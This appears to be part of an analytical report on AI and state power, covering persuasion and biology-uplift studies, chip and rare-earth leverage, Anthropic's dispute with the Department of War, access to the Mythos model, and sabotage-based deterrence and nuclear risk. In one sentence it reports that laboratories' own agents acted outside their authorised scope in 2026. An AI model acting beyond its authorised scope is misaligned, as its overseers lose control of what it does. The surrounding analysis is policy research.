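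Persuading a government this way would be much harder. The participants had agreed to take part in a paid study, a typical political conversation lasted 14 minutes, and giving up 21 pence is much easier than giving up a tariff. A trade minister can end the conversation, ask advisers to check the claims, or use another AI to answer them. A persuaded minister would still need the support of a cabinet and perhaps a parliament, whose members have their own interests.

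Foreign governments could try to persuade voters instead. If a campaign had such conversations with a tenth of the electorate and the remaining effect was 1.9 points, average opinion would move by about 0.2 points on the 100-point scale. That might decide a very close vote, especially if the campaign talked to people many times or shortly before the vote. But the campaign would have to get millions of people to hold long conversations with it, and its opponents would be trying to do the same.

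### Laboratory work

AI helped beginners much less in a biology laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to work through tasks that modelled the production of a virus. All could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. None of the participants had an instructor, and the staff who judged their results didn't know who had used AI.

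Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Two more successes in the AI group would have reversed the order. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial expecting about 19% to succeed without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Even if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting the effect.

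The results for partial progress were more favourable to AI. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and 69% of its members succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range is 0.74 to 2.6, so AI may have provided no benefit or a substantial one.

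The models were often wrong about which materials to use, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone than by reading instructions. People who used AI more did not do noticeably better at growing cells.

Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes. Their participants were also beginners, whereas a state's weapons laboratory employs experts who can recognise a wrong answer and know how to handle the equipment. The trial is therefore evidence that those models did not give amateurs a large new ability, but it provides almost no evidence on whether better AI would help one state's scientists outpace another's.

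### Feedback, physical action and adaptation

The same model can be much more useful in one of these contests than in another. Claude Opus 4.6 raised three times as much money as professional fundraisers, yet it got only halfway through "The Last Ones" on average. Three differences between the contests help to explain such results:

| Contest | How soon the result is visible | Physical action needed | How an opponent can adapt |
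|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | Often within seconds | Little | Repair or disconnect systems, remove the intruder |
| War | Hours for a strike, often years for the political aim | Weapons, fuel and troops | Hide, disperse, retaliate |
| Persuasion | After each reply, but months for lasting change | None | Stop listening, argue back with AI |
| Laboratory work | Days or weeks | Skilled hands and equipment | None in the experiment itself, though a rival can copy the result |

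Fast feedback lets a model try many times and keep what works. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) estimates that six experts might need a year and about a million dollars to produce one promising idea for breaking a code, while AI could generate and test a thousand candidate methods in minutes for a few hundred dollars. Most of these methods would be useless, but that hardly matters when each test takes so little time and money. Even a very capable model has to choose its experiments carefully in a laboratory where every test takes a week.

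A better model gives less of an advantage in contests that require physical action, because the leader has to build or move something before it benefits. A code-breaking method could be useful on the day someone finds it, whereas a new missile needs years of testing and production.

An opponent's ability to adapt has a less consistent effect. Software companies can sometimes repair a flaw within hours of learning about it, so a successful cyberattack may work only briefly. Armed forces replace major weapons much more slowly. The United States began building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020, expects to finish it in 2031, and plans to keep the class in service until late in the century. If a country used AI to find a reliable way to detect such submarines, their owner might need decades to replace them, so even a short lead in AI could bring a long-lasting military advantage. In November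 2025, Generous and colleagues at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority, but they added that another country would try to keep such a discovery secret.

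## Whether those who own AI can command those they depend on

A company with the best AI model still buys its chips from other companies, and the makers of those chips need metals that a rival country refines. Owning AI therefore gives leverage only over people who need it more than the owner needs them. In 2025 and 2026, governments and companies tried several times to use their control of chips, minerals or models to force concessions from others. Their demands and the results are mostly on record.

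### Unequal dependence

Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye argued in *Power and Interdependence* (1977) that influence between trading partners comes from unequal dependence. Both partners lose if trade stops, but the one that would lose less can threaten to stop it. "Sensitivity" is their term for the loss a country suffers before it can change its policies, and "vulnerability" is their term for the loss that remains after it has adjusted. Two countries that import equal shares of their oil may suffer equally in the first weeks of an embargo. If only one of them has old wells it can reopen, the other is more vulnerable.

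A simple version of the idea is:

A's leverage over B = B's loss from a cutoff − A's loss from the same cutoff

Suppose A supplies B with chips and then stops. With invented figures, in billions of dollars a month:

| Time since the cutoff | B's loss | A's loss | A's leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| One year | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Three years | 1 | 2 | −1 |

B's loss falls as it finds other suppliers or learns to manage with fewer chips, while A goes on losing sales. By the third year the cutoff hurts A more than B. A therefore gains most if B gives in to the threat before A carries it out.

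Even a large difference in losses may not be enough, because B also considers what A is demanding. B should give way only if:

chance that A carries out the threat × B's loss from the cutoff > cost of giving way

Suppose country A threatens to cut off country B's supply of chips unless B meets a demand. If B expects a cutoff to cost it a total of $100 billion and thinks A is 50% likely to go through with it, B should accept only demands that cost less than $50 billion. A might therefore be able to use the threat to get a lower tariff, but not a change of government.

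### Control of a network's hubs

Keohane and Nye wrote mainly about pairs of countries. Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman's *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) is about networks in which nearly everyone depends on the same few hubs. Suppose 100 banks want to send one another payment instructions. Linking every pair directly would take 4,950 connections, but a central messaging service needs only 100. Each new member makes the service more useful to the others, so most banks end up using the same one.

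A government with authority over a network's hub can shut others out of the network, which Farrell and Newman call the "chokepoint effect", and watch what passes through it, which they call the "panopticon effect". Their main example is SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorist financing. In 2012, under American and European pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks. An AI laboratory that serves foreign customers from its own data centres could do both, since it can close a customer's account and usually see what the customer asks.

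A government can use a hub against others only if its laws and agencies can make the hub's owners obey. Doing so encourages those others to find a way around the hub, which is easier when each can switch alone. A factory can buy magnets from a new supplier as soon as one exists, but a bank that leaves SWIFT by itself can reach hardly any other banks.

Building a new supplier can take years, though. In 2010 China reportedly stopped rare-earth shipments to Japan after the Japanese coastguard arrested a Chinese fishing captain. Japan released the captain and later helped finance Lynas, an Australian producer. Over the next decade, China's share of Japan's rare-earth imports fell from about 90% to about 60%. Stopping the shipments had weakened China's leverage over Japan, but China kept most of it.

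### Chips against rare earths

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, some of which go into strong magnets for motors, missiles and factory machinery. China mined 60% of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024 and refined 91%, according to International Energy Agency figures in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). The United States wanted a steady supply, while China wanted lower tariffs and fewer limits on the technology its companies could buy, including chips.

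China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024. Many people saw this as retaliation for President Biden's latest limits on chip technology, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). China added controls on seven rare earths in April 2025, after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world. In May the two governments agreed in Geneva to cut tariffs, and China promised to suspend or remove the other measures it had taken since 2 April, according to the White House (2025).

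American manufacturers still had trouble getting magnets. Washington stopped sales of chip-design software to China at the end of May and allowed them again in early July, after Beijing promised to approve more exports. Washington also agreed to let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier controls. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the H20 was part of the deal over magnets. China had thus already used rare earths to win some relief from chip controls.

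The dispute grew again in the autumn. On 29 September, the US Commerce Department issued its "Affiliates Rule", which extended the restrictions on blacklisted companies to any company at least half owned by them. Ten days later, China's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) claimed authority over goods that other countries make with Chinese rare earths. From December, a foreign manufacturer would need a Chinese licence to export certain magnets, parts and chipmaking materials if listed Chinese metals made up at least 0.1% of their value, or $2 of a $2,000 part. The ministry would generally refuse licences for military users, and would decide case by case on applications involving advanced chips or AI with potential military uses.

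White & Case's *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls* says that China's new rules closely resembled American ones, including in their treatment of companies half-owned by blacklisted firms. In *MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on China's Recent Economic and Trade Policies and Measures*, China's commerce ministry said that its controls were not bans and that every compliant civilian application could get approval. It accused Washington of a double standard, since the American control list covers more than 3,000 items and the Chinese one about 900. According to Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025), a ministry spokesman presented the measures partly as a response to the American Affiliates Rule. Trump answered within a day by threatening a 100% tariff and controls on critical software.

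Trump and Xi Jinping settled the matter for a year when they met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) called the result a "massive victory" and listed what each side would do. The main terms were:

| China | United States |
|---|---|
| Suspend the rare-earth controls of 9 October | Suspend the Affiliates Rule for a year |
| Issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite | Cut tariffs on Chinese goods by 10 percentage points |
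| Suspend its retaliatory tariffs since March 2025 | Keep its higher "reciprocal" tariffs suspended for another year |
| Buy at least 25 million tonnes of American soybeans a year until 2028 | Suspend its measures against Chinese shipping for a year |

The two suspensions in the top row were an explicit exchange. The law firm Pillsbury quotes a Chinese statement that pairs them, and the Commerce Department is unlikely to have suspended a rule it had issued a month earlier without some pressure. In Dahl's terms, the rare-earth controls greatly raised the chance that the United States would suspend the rule. They did not get Beijing everything it wanted, since the American concessions did not include lifting the controls on Nvidia's strongest chips. Trump did allow sales of the H200, a much better chip than the H20, in December 2025, but it is unclear whether the rare-earth controls influenced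 that decision.

China's minerals therefore gave it the most leverage over recent American measures that Washington could reverse with little loss. It had less leverage over the older controls on the best chips and chipmaking machines, because Washington values those controls as protection for its lead.

America's chips did less to secure its supply of minerals. The White House described the promised general licences as the "de facto removal" of every control China had imposed since 2023. *China strictly adhering to China-US trade agreement* (Wang, 2025) reports that when journalists asked the Chinese ministry three weeks after the summit whether the two sides were still negotiating over them, it replied that it was strictly following the agreement. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), China agreed during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 to "address" American concerns about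 shortages of yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was still urging China to carry out its Busan commitments "fully and immediately". A former senior official told The National that some people in the government thought China had overpromised and underdelivered.

A country can have most of the world's AI chips and still be short of refined yttrium. The chip controls slow China's AI development whether or not Beijing cooperates, but a dependable supply of minerals requires Chinese officials to keep approving licences. They can delay licences one at a time without openly breaking the agreement. China's other concessions are also hard to attribute to chips, because Washington was threatening very high tariffs at the same time, and China needs the American market.

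Each side can still threaten the other with export controls. The Commerce Department suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year, after which it would return automatically unless the department acted, according to Morrison Foerster's *United States and China Reach Trade Agreement*. In November 2026 the two governments extended the truce only to 10 January 2027. China also extended the suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony, but it still requires licences and refuses exports for American military use, Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told VOA.

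China's hold on minerals did not deter the United States from announcing, in the same month, tighter limits on China's access to chips and plans for a 20% tariff. China extended its suspension eight days after the chip announcement. It may have wanted to save a costly threat for a larger dispute, or to avoid giving other countries another reason to build refineries.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

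In 2026 the US government also had a dispute with one of its own suppliers. The Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The department replied that a private vendor could not dictate how the department used technology it had bought.

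The company says it had already given up every other restriction. In its court petition, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, it says the department began using Claude in March 2025 and demanded unrestricted lawful use that September. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, describes the restrictions as broader. In a CNBC interview quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he said Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which would make Claude useless to many defence contractors.

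Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth first considered forcing Anthropic to supply its technology under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry. Within days he instead designated the company a "supply chain risk", a label officials had previously reserved for firms tied to foreign adversaries. Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* reports that the designation required military contractors to stop doing business with Anthropic, which had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million.

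Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked one designation temporarily in March and permanently on 27 August. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that she found the government had wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic for criticising it. She also saw a contradiction in Hegseth's plans, because using the Defense Production Act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, and days later he called it a threat. Lin accepted that the department was free to choose another vendor.

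The appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law on 25 September, by two votes to one. The majority said it had no reason to doubt that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but that the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Anthropic admits that it trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and the majority thought the department could reasonably fear that the company would build Claude to refuse work the contract allowed.

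The two courts disagreed about the department's dependence on its supplier. Lin found that Anthropic had no backdoor into models that the government had already installed. The government later dropped its claim that the company could alter them, but the appeals court thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could send out updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On that reasoning, any developer has some hold over a customer who cannot train a comparable model. Developers do not fully control the models they own, however. In 2026 laboratories' own agents acted outside their authorised scope.

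The department can now keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, though the ruling does not bar other federal agencies from buying Anthropic's products. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed this on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Michael said on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk, and he gave no hint of a settlement.

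So far, neither side has got what it wanted from the other. The government could punish Anthropic but could not make it drop its two restrictions. Military contracts were a small part of what the company stood to earn. The article *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, about 400 times the maximum value of its Pentagon contract. Anthropic says the exclusion cost it billions in lost business, though no court has confirmed that figure. If it is right, the company was willing to lose a lot of money to keep the restrictions, or to keep its reputation for standing by them.

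Claude gave Anthropic only brief leverage over the department. American forces kept using it in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed, which suggests that they could not replace it immediately. But other companies were selling capable models, and the department began removing Claude from its work. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer argued that a government that dislikes a model can simply not buy it. That is a fair argument against the designation, but making it meant conceding that the government could do without Claude.

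If Lin is right about the motive, the designation may have been aimed at other companies as well. A developer that saw what happened to Anthropic might accept the department's terms without a dispute. Testing this would require comparing what other laboratories agreed to before and after February 2026, but their military contracts are mostly secret.

### The dealings over Mythos

The government had fewer alternatives to Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that performed much better than its predecessors in simulated cyberattacks. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026, about a month after the designation, and gave access to selected organisations, including the National Security Agency, which is part of the Department of War.

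Later that month the White House was drafting an order to let agencies work around the designation and use Mythos, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*. In May, Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment". Lin cited the government's continuing talks about the model as evidence that it did not really regard Anthropic as a saboteur.

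Anthropic got a hearing at the White House because of Mythos, but its dispute with the department continued. In late November the designation was still in force, and Michael said the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities". Officials had accepted Anthropic's help with software flaws while rejecting its terms for weapons. Baldwin would have expected this, since being hard to replace in one context does not necessarily help in another.

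The government also had a say in who else could use the model. In April Anthropic wanted to extend access from roughly 50 organisations to 120, and the White House objected. An official said that more users would increase the risk of misuse, and that Anthropic might not have enough compute to serve them without slowing the service to federal agencies. The company's shortage of chips also affected the government, because every additional customer competed with the National Security Agency for the same machines.

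### Allies' access to American models

By mid-2026 the administration was using export controls to restrict other countries' access to Mythos and to Claude Fable, another of Anthropic's strongest models. It also had OpenAI release GPT-5.6 in stages. The Commerce Department then lifted the controls on Mythos and Fable but kept the power to withdraw access again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*. Anthropic could go ahead with a plan to offer Mythos to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries.

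The US government found it easier to stop AI labs from selling their models than to make them sell on its terms. OpenAI and Anthropic both complied with the limits on release, but months of pressure had not changed Anthropic's conditions for military use. Releasing a model without permission is illegal and easy for officials to detect, whereas officials need much more cooperation from a company to make it train a model for work it objects to.

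The allies disagreed with Washington about the terms of access. Trump complained that Europe was "losing their way entrepreneurially". Thomas Regnier, a spokesman for the European Commission, said the EU was looking forward to further talks with Anthropic about Mythos, but that EU laws were "not up for negotiation". Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, wanted trusted partners to help set the controls rather than have them imposed.

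In the meantime, the EU had access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, an OpenAI model for cyber defence. This reduced its dependence on Anthropic but not on the United States, because the Commerce Department could restrict OpenAI's model as well. Some security work requires neither company's model. The security researcher Stanislav Fort showed that eight much smaller models could detect a flaw that Anthropic had presented as a discovery by Mythos, though recognising one known flaw is much easier than finding thousands of new ones.

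Washington needed the allies too. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, an agreement on securing the supply chain for AI and the minerals it requires. The EU and several European governments joined in the week before the controls on Mythos and Fable ended. Axios reports no bargain, though the timing would fit one, and the Europeans had their own reason to join, since they also depend on Chinese rare earths. Europe has its own chokepoint in ASML's lithography machines, but using it against Washington would be risky because ASML makes important parts of the machines in the United States.

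The restrictions' clearest effect was to cut off allies' access for a time. There is little evidence that they changed any ally's policy, and Regnier's statement is some evidence that they did not change European law. They may also have weakened America's position in later disputes. A. J. Bhadelia of the Canadian AI company Cohere told Axios that governments had decided to join Pax Silica, work with American technology where they could and "build around what we can't". Cohere would profit from such a decision, but Farrell and Newman also predict this reaction.

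The allies could replace American models sooner than the United States could replace Chinese refineries. AISI estimates that open-weight models match the best closed ones at cyber tasks within four to seven months. This implies that a cutoff would set an ally back by about that much, provided developers keep releasing open-weight models. An ally that switched would still need chips, most of them American designs that Washington can also restrict, but the chips already in its data centres would keep working.

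## Whether rivals can resist or prevent a leader's advantage

A country that expects a rival to overtake it can act while it is still strong, by attacking the rival, sabotaging its work or demanding guarantees. The more decisive an advantage in AI looks in advance, the more reason other countries have to stop anyone from getting it.

### Why a weakening state may act early

Wars destroy things that both sides want. Two governments that agree on who would probably win could divide the disputed goods accordingly and avoid those losses. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives two main reasons why they may fail to do so. The first is that they may conceal or exaggerate their strength, and so misjudge each other. The second, known as a commitment problem, is that the bargain may rest on a promise that one side will later have no reason to keep.

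A rising state can promise to remain moderate, but nobody can hold it to that promise once it is stronger. Fearon stresses that a declining state may attack even if it does not expect to be attacked, because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows when this leads to war between states that care about the future almost as much as the present:

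Δ(1 − d) > d

Δ is the increase in the rising state's chance of winning a war, and d is the share of the disputed goods that a war would destroy.

Suppose the leader in AI would have a 40% chance of winning a war today and a 70% chance after its next advance, and that war would destroy 20% of what the two sides are disputing. If the rival fights now, it has a 60% chance of keeping the remaining 80%, so it can expect 48% of the original total on average. If it waits, the leader can demand what it would then expect to get from a war, which is 70% of 80%, or 56%. That would leave the rival with 44%, so it does better by fighting now. If the leader's chance rose only to 60%, the rival could keep 52% by waiting. In this example, the rival does better by fighting now only if the leader's chance of winning would rise by more than 25 percentage points.

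Both sides would do better with an even split than with war, since fighting now is worth only 32% to the leader. But the rival knows that the leader could demand 56% a year later.

The formula also implies that no shift in power justifies a war that destroys half or more of what is in dispute, because Δ cannot exceed 1. A nuclear war would destroy far more than half, so a nuclear-armed rival has good reason to look for a less destructive option. If sabotage destroyed only 2% of what is in dispute, a shift of little more than two percentage points would justify it. This assumes that sabotage settles the dispute permanently, as war does in Powell's model, but in practice it might only delay the shift.

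Fearon's main example is 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia could not credibly promise to stay out of Austria's way in the Balkans once it became stronger. But the Germans also hoped that Russia would back down that July, so Fearon thinks this fear made them more willing to risk war but did not cause it by itself.

A rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by giving away part of its new strength. A leader in AI might do this by sharing its models or selling more chips. Delaney suggests in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that the United States could train its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block any attempt to build an AI without that rule. He doubts that Washington would accept this constraint, and other governments would need a way to verify that it had.

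### A deterrent based on sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using this danger to restrain states. Under "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, a state would hold back from trying to become the only one with superintelligence because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals would start with covert sabotage, then escalate to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and finally wider hostilities.

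The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after being attacked. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say the likeness is limited because MAD relies on the threat of retaliation, whereas MAIM relies on the threat of stopping a project before it succeeds. They compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, and argue that it can therefore work even if the victim never learns who sabotaged its project.

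*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that such a deterrent would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and could disrupt it. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to discuss which projects they would attack, to avoid protecting their own projects in ways that look like preparation to seek dominance, and eventually to allow inspections.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) sets a stricter test for deterrence. MIRI, a research institute that favours halting the development of superintelligence, says there must be a red line that anyone pursuing the forbidden goal has to cross. Others must make the line clear beforehand, be able to detect a crossing, and be able and willing to respond. The response must also be severe enough that a rational government would decide the goal isn't worth it. MIRI accepts that states will not stay passive while a rival builds superintelligence,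 but it doubts that MAIM meets these conditions.

### Detecting a dangerous project

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that spies can count a country's chips and data centres, but these counts may not reveal much about how close it is to superintelligence. A new algorithm can matter as much as new hardware, and DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, the United States might mistake this for a race to superintelligence and attack. It might also fail to detect a real superintelligence project.

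Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the line for sabotage at AI systems that do AI research with no human involvement. MIRI objects that the share of research done by AI rises gradually, so a developer could approach the line in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. Even developers cannot predict what their next model will be able to do. Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to lead to them, but MIRI points out that a government needs inspections before it can target that threat properly.

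Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put months or years between fully automated research and superintelligence, which leaves time to act. They add that vague red lines can deter rivals. Nobody knows exactly how destructive a cyberattack on American infrastructure would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and rivals seem unwilling to test that threshold. But a power grid failure is obvious to everyone, whereas AI research takes place inside buildings that foreigners cannot enter. Vague red lines are much less useful for AI research because a rival may cross them undetected.

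### Dispersed computers and repeated sabotage

Even a government that found the right project might be unable to stop it. MIRI cites Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges but probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. A developer can spread its chips over several sites, use different kinds of hardware and restart training from a saved copy. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began a larger and more secret nuclear programme.

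Hendrycks and Khoja argue that frontier AI needs data centres too large and too hot to hide easily underground. Protecting them would take time and money that the developer could otherwise spend on research. An Iranian drone has already hit an Amazon data centre in the Gulf, which supports their view that these sites are vulnerable. But destroying dozens of sites on the territory of a nuclear power would be much harder.

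Sabotage that only delays a leader may be enough to prevent its advantage. A six-month delay would shrink a seven-month lead to one month, though the lead would stay the same if both sides lost six months. MIRI has often seen both sides use covert sabotage in war games about superintelligence, and AI development in those games slowed but did not stop. Such games reflect the players' assumptions, so they are weak evidence about what governments would do. But they suggest that a state that is good at sabotage and poor at AI could gain the most from it. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason to use sabotage than China, which can hope to catch up.

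### The risk of escalation

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary on *Superintelligence Strategy*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) question whether the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they observe that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well pursue the project. To deter such a state, rivals would have to threaten something worse than the loss of the project, and MIRI considers such threats far more dangerous.

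Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat of sabotage would be useful even against a determined state, because it would make fully automated research riskier than slower methods. They also blame the danger of war on the race itself. They are right that rivals would have a motive for sabotage even without MAIM. But a government that prepares for sabotage and announces what would trigger it makes it harder to back down.

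*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if better security made AI projects very hard to hack or sabotage covertly, MAIM would depend on the threat of missile strikes alone. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise against some kinds of protection. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, instead recommend making the AI industry more resilient so that neither side feels pressed to strike or to win the race. Their advice makes sense if a country can survive coming second, but otherwise rivals may see efforts to protect an AI project as a reason to attack before the protection is complete.

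Delaney gives a 70% chance that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60% chance that it would then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The chance that the whole argument holds is their product, about 25%. The figures are his personal judgements, but they show how quickly confidence falls across several uncertain steps.

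### Whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence

A leader in AI that wanted to dominate a nuclear power would first have to escape retaliation. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the smallest prize that would make a disarming strike worthwhile:

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, D is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I is the cost of the effort. Suppose D is 1,000 and I is 10. With a 50% chance of success, the prize would have to be worth 1,020 to justify a strike. The required value falls to 122 at 90% and to about 20 at 99%. AI could therefore weaken deterrence by raising the chance of success, even if a strike could still fail.

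*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* concludes that a race to AGI has no equivalent of nuclear retaliation, because the winner would dominate the loser in every field. This conclusion assumes that the winner could use AGI to destroy the loser's nuclear weapons, intercept them or prevent anyone from ordering their use.

**Finding submarines and mobile launchers.** The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that better sensors and more accurate missiles were already making hidden weapons easier to destroy. AI could make these weapons even easier to find by combining faint signals from many sensors. Generous and colleagues list new ways of identifying undersea vehicles among the problems suited to AI, which can test many ideas at low cost. They add that a defender would be slow to respond, since even modest changes to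 a warhead typically take a decade.

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 that AI was unlikely to end mutual assured destruction. An attacker needs extraordinary confidence that it has found all of the defender's nuclear weapons, and it cannot rehearse the attack. The defender can also use decoys and AI to hide its weapons better. In the Gulf War of 1991, the coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq in military technology, by Leopold Aschenbrenner's estimate. Yet its aircraft hunted Iraq's mobile Scud launchers for weeks, and the US Air Force could not confirm in its later survey that they had destroyed even one.

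The chance of destroying every weapon falls quickly as their number grows:

| Chance of destroying each target | Chance of destroying all of 10 submarines | Chance of destroying all of 100 launchers |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | Less than 0.01% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The table assumes that each success is independent of the others. But a new way of detecting submarines might reveal all ten at once, which is why such a breakthrough would be so dangerous. A single countermeasure that the attacker hadn't discovered could also protect all ten.

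**Intercepting missiles.** AI could help tell warheads from decoys and guide interceptors, but the defender still has to build enough interceptors. If each has a 90% chance of hitting, firing two at each of 100 warheads would take 200 interceptors and stop 99 warheads on average. If every warhead travels with ten indistinguishable decoys, the defender needs 2,200. AI that could recognise every decoy would reduce that to 200 again. The United States has 44 interceptors designed to protect its territory from long-range missiles, and they have hit their targets in little more than half their tests. A rival could also respond to better defences with more warheads, or with low-flying cruise missiles and nuclear torpedoes that these interceptors cannot reach.

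**Disrupting command.** An attacker might try to block the order to retaliate. AI's progress against simulated company networks makes this more plausible than it was a few years ago. Delaney points out, however, that a state can keep its nuclear command systems disconnected from outside networks. Disconnection is not complete protection, since Stuxnet reached centrifuges that were not on the internet. As another safeguard, British submarine commanders carry sealed letters from the prime minister with instructions to follow if the government has been destroyed.

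A state that feared for its command system could also automate retaliation, as the Soviet Union did in part with its Dead Hand system. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) explains why this is dangerous. A Soviet computer program that assessed the risk of an American first strike contributed to a scare in 1983, when the Soviet Union put nuclear forces on higher alert during a NATO exercise. An AI leader that made its rivals doubt their ability to retaliate might therefore face weapons that are quicker to fire.

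AI would be most threatening if it improved all three methods together. Suppose a rival has 300 warheads. If a strike destroys 90% of them, 30 remain. If disrupted communications prevent half of those from being launched, and interceptors stop 80% of the rest, three get through. Even after such a successful attack, the attacker could lose up to three cities. Few aims would justify that loss, though a leader might accept it if they believed a rival was about to gain permanent control of the world.

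### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The American monopoly on atomic bombs lasted from the summer of 1945 until the Soviet test of 29 August 1949. Secretary of State James Byrnes hoped the bombs would make the Soviet Union easier to deal with. At a conference in London in September 1945, the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, joked about the bomb and made few concessions.

During these four years, the Soviet Union tightened its control of eastern Europe, rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy and supported a Communist takeover in Czechoslovakia. In June 1948 it cut off the land routes to West Berlin. President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain, but they were not equipped to carry atomic bombs. The Soviet Union lifted the blockade 11 months later, after an airlift had kept the city supplied.

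The bomb may still have restrained Stalin. Soviet forces did not shoot down the transport planes or attack western Europe, but nobody knows whether they would have done so otherwise. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway concludes that the monopoly made Soviet leaders more careful about using force but also, because they did not want to look intimidated, less willing to compromise. In Dahl's terms, the bomb may have had a positive effect on Soviet restraint and a negative effect on Soviet willingness to compromise.

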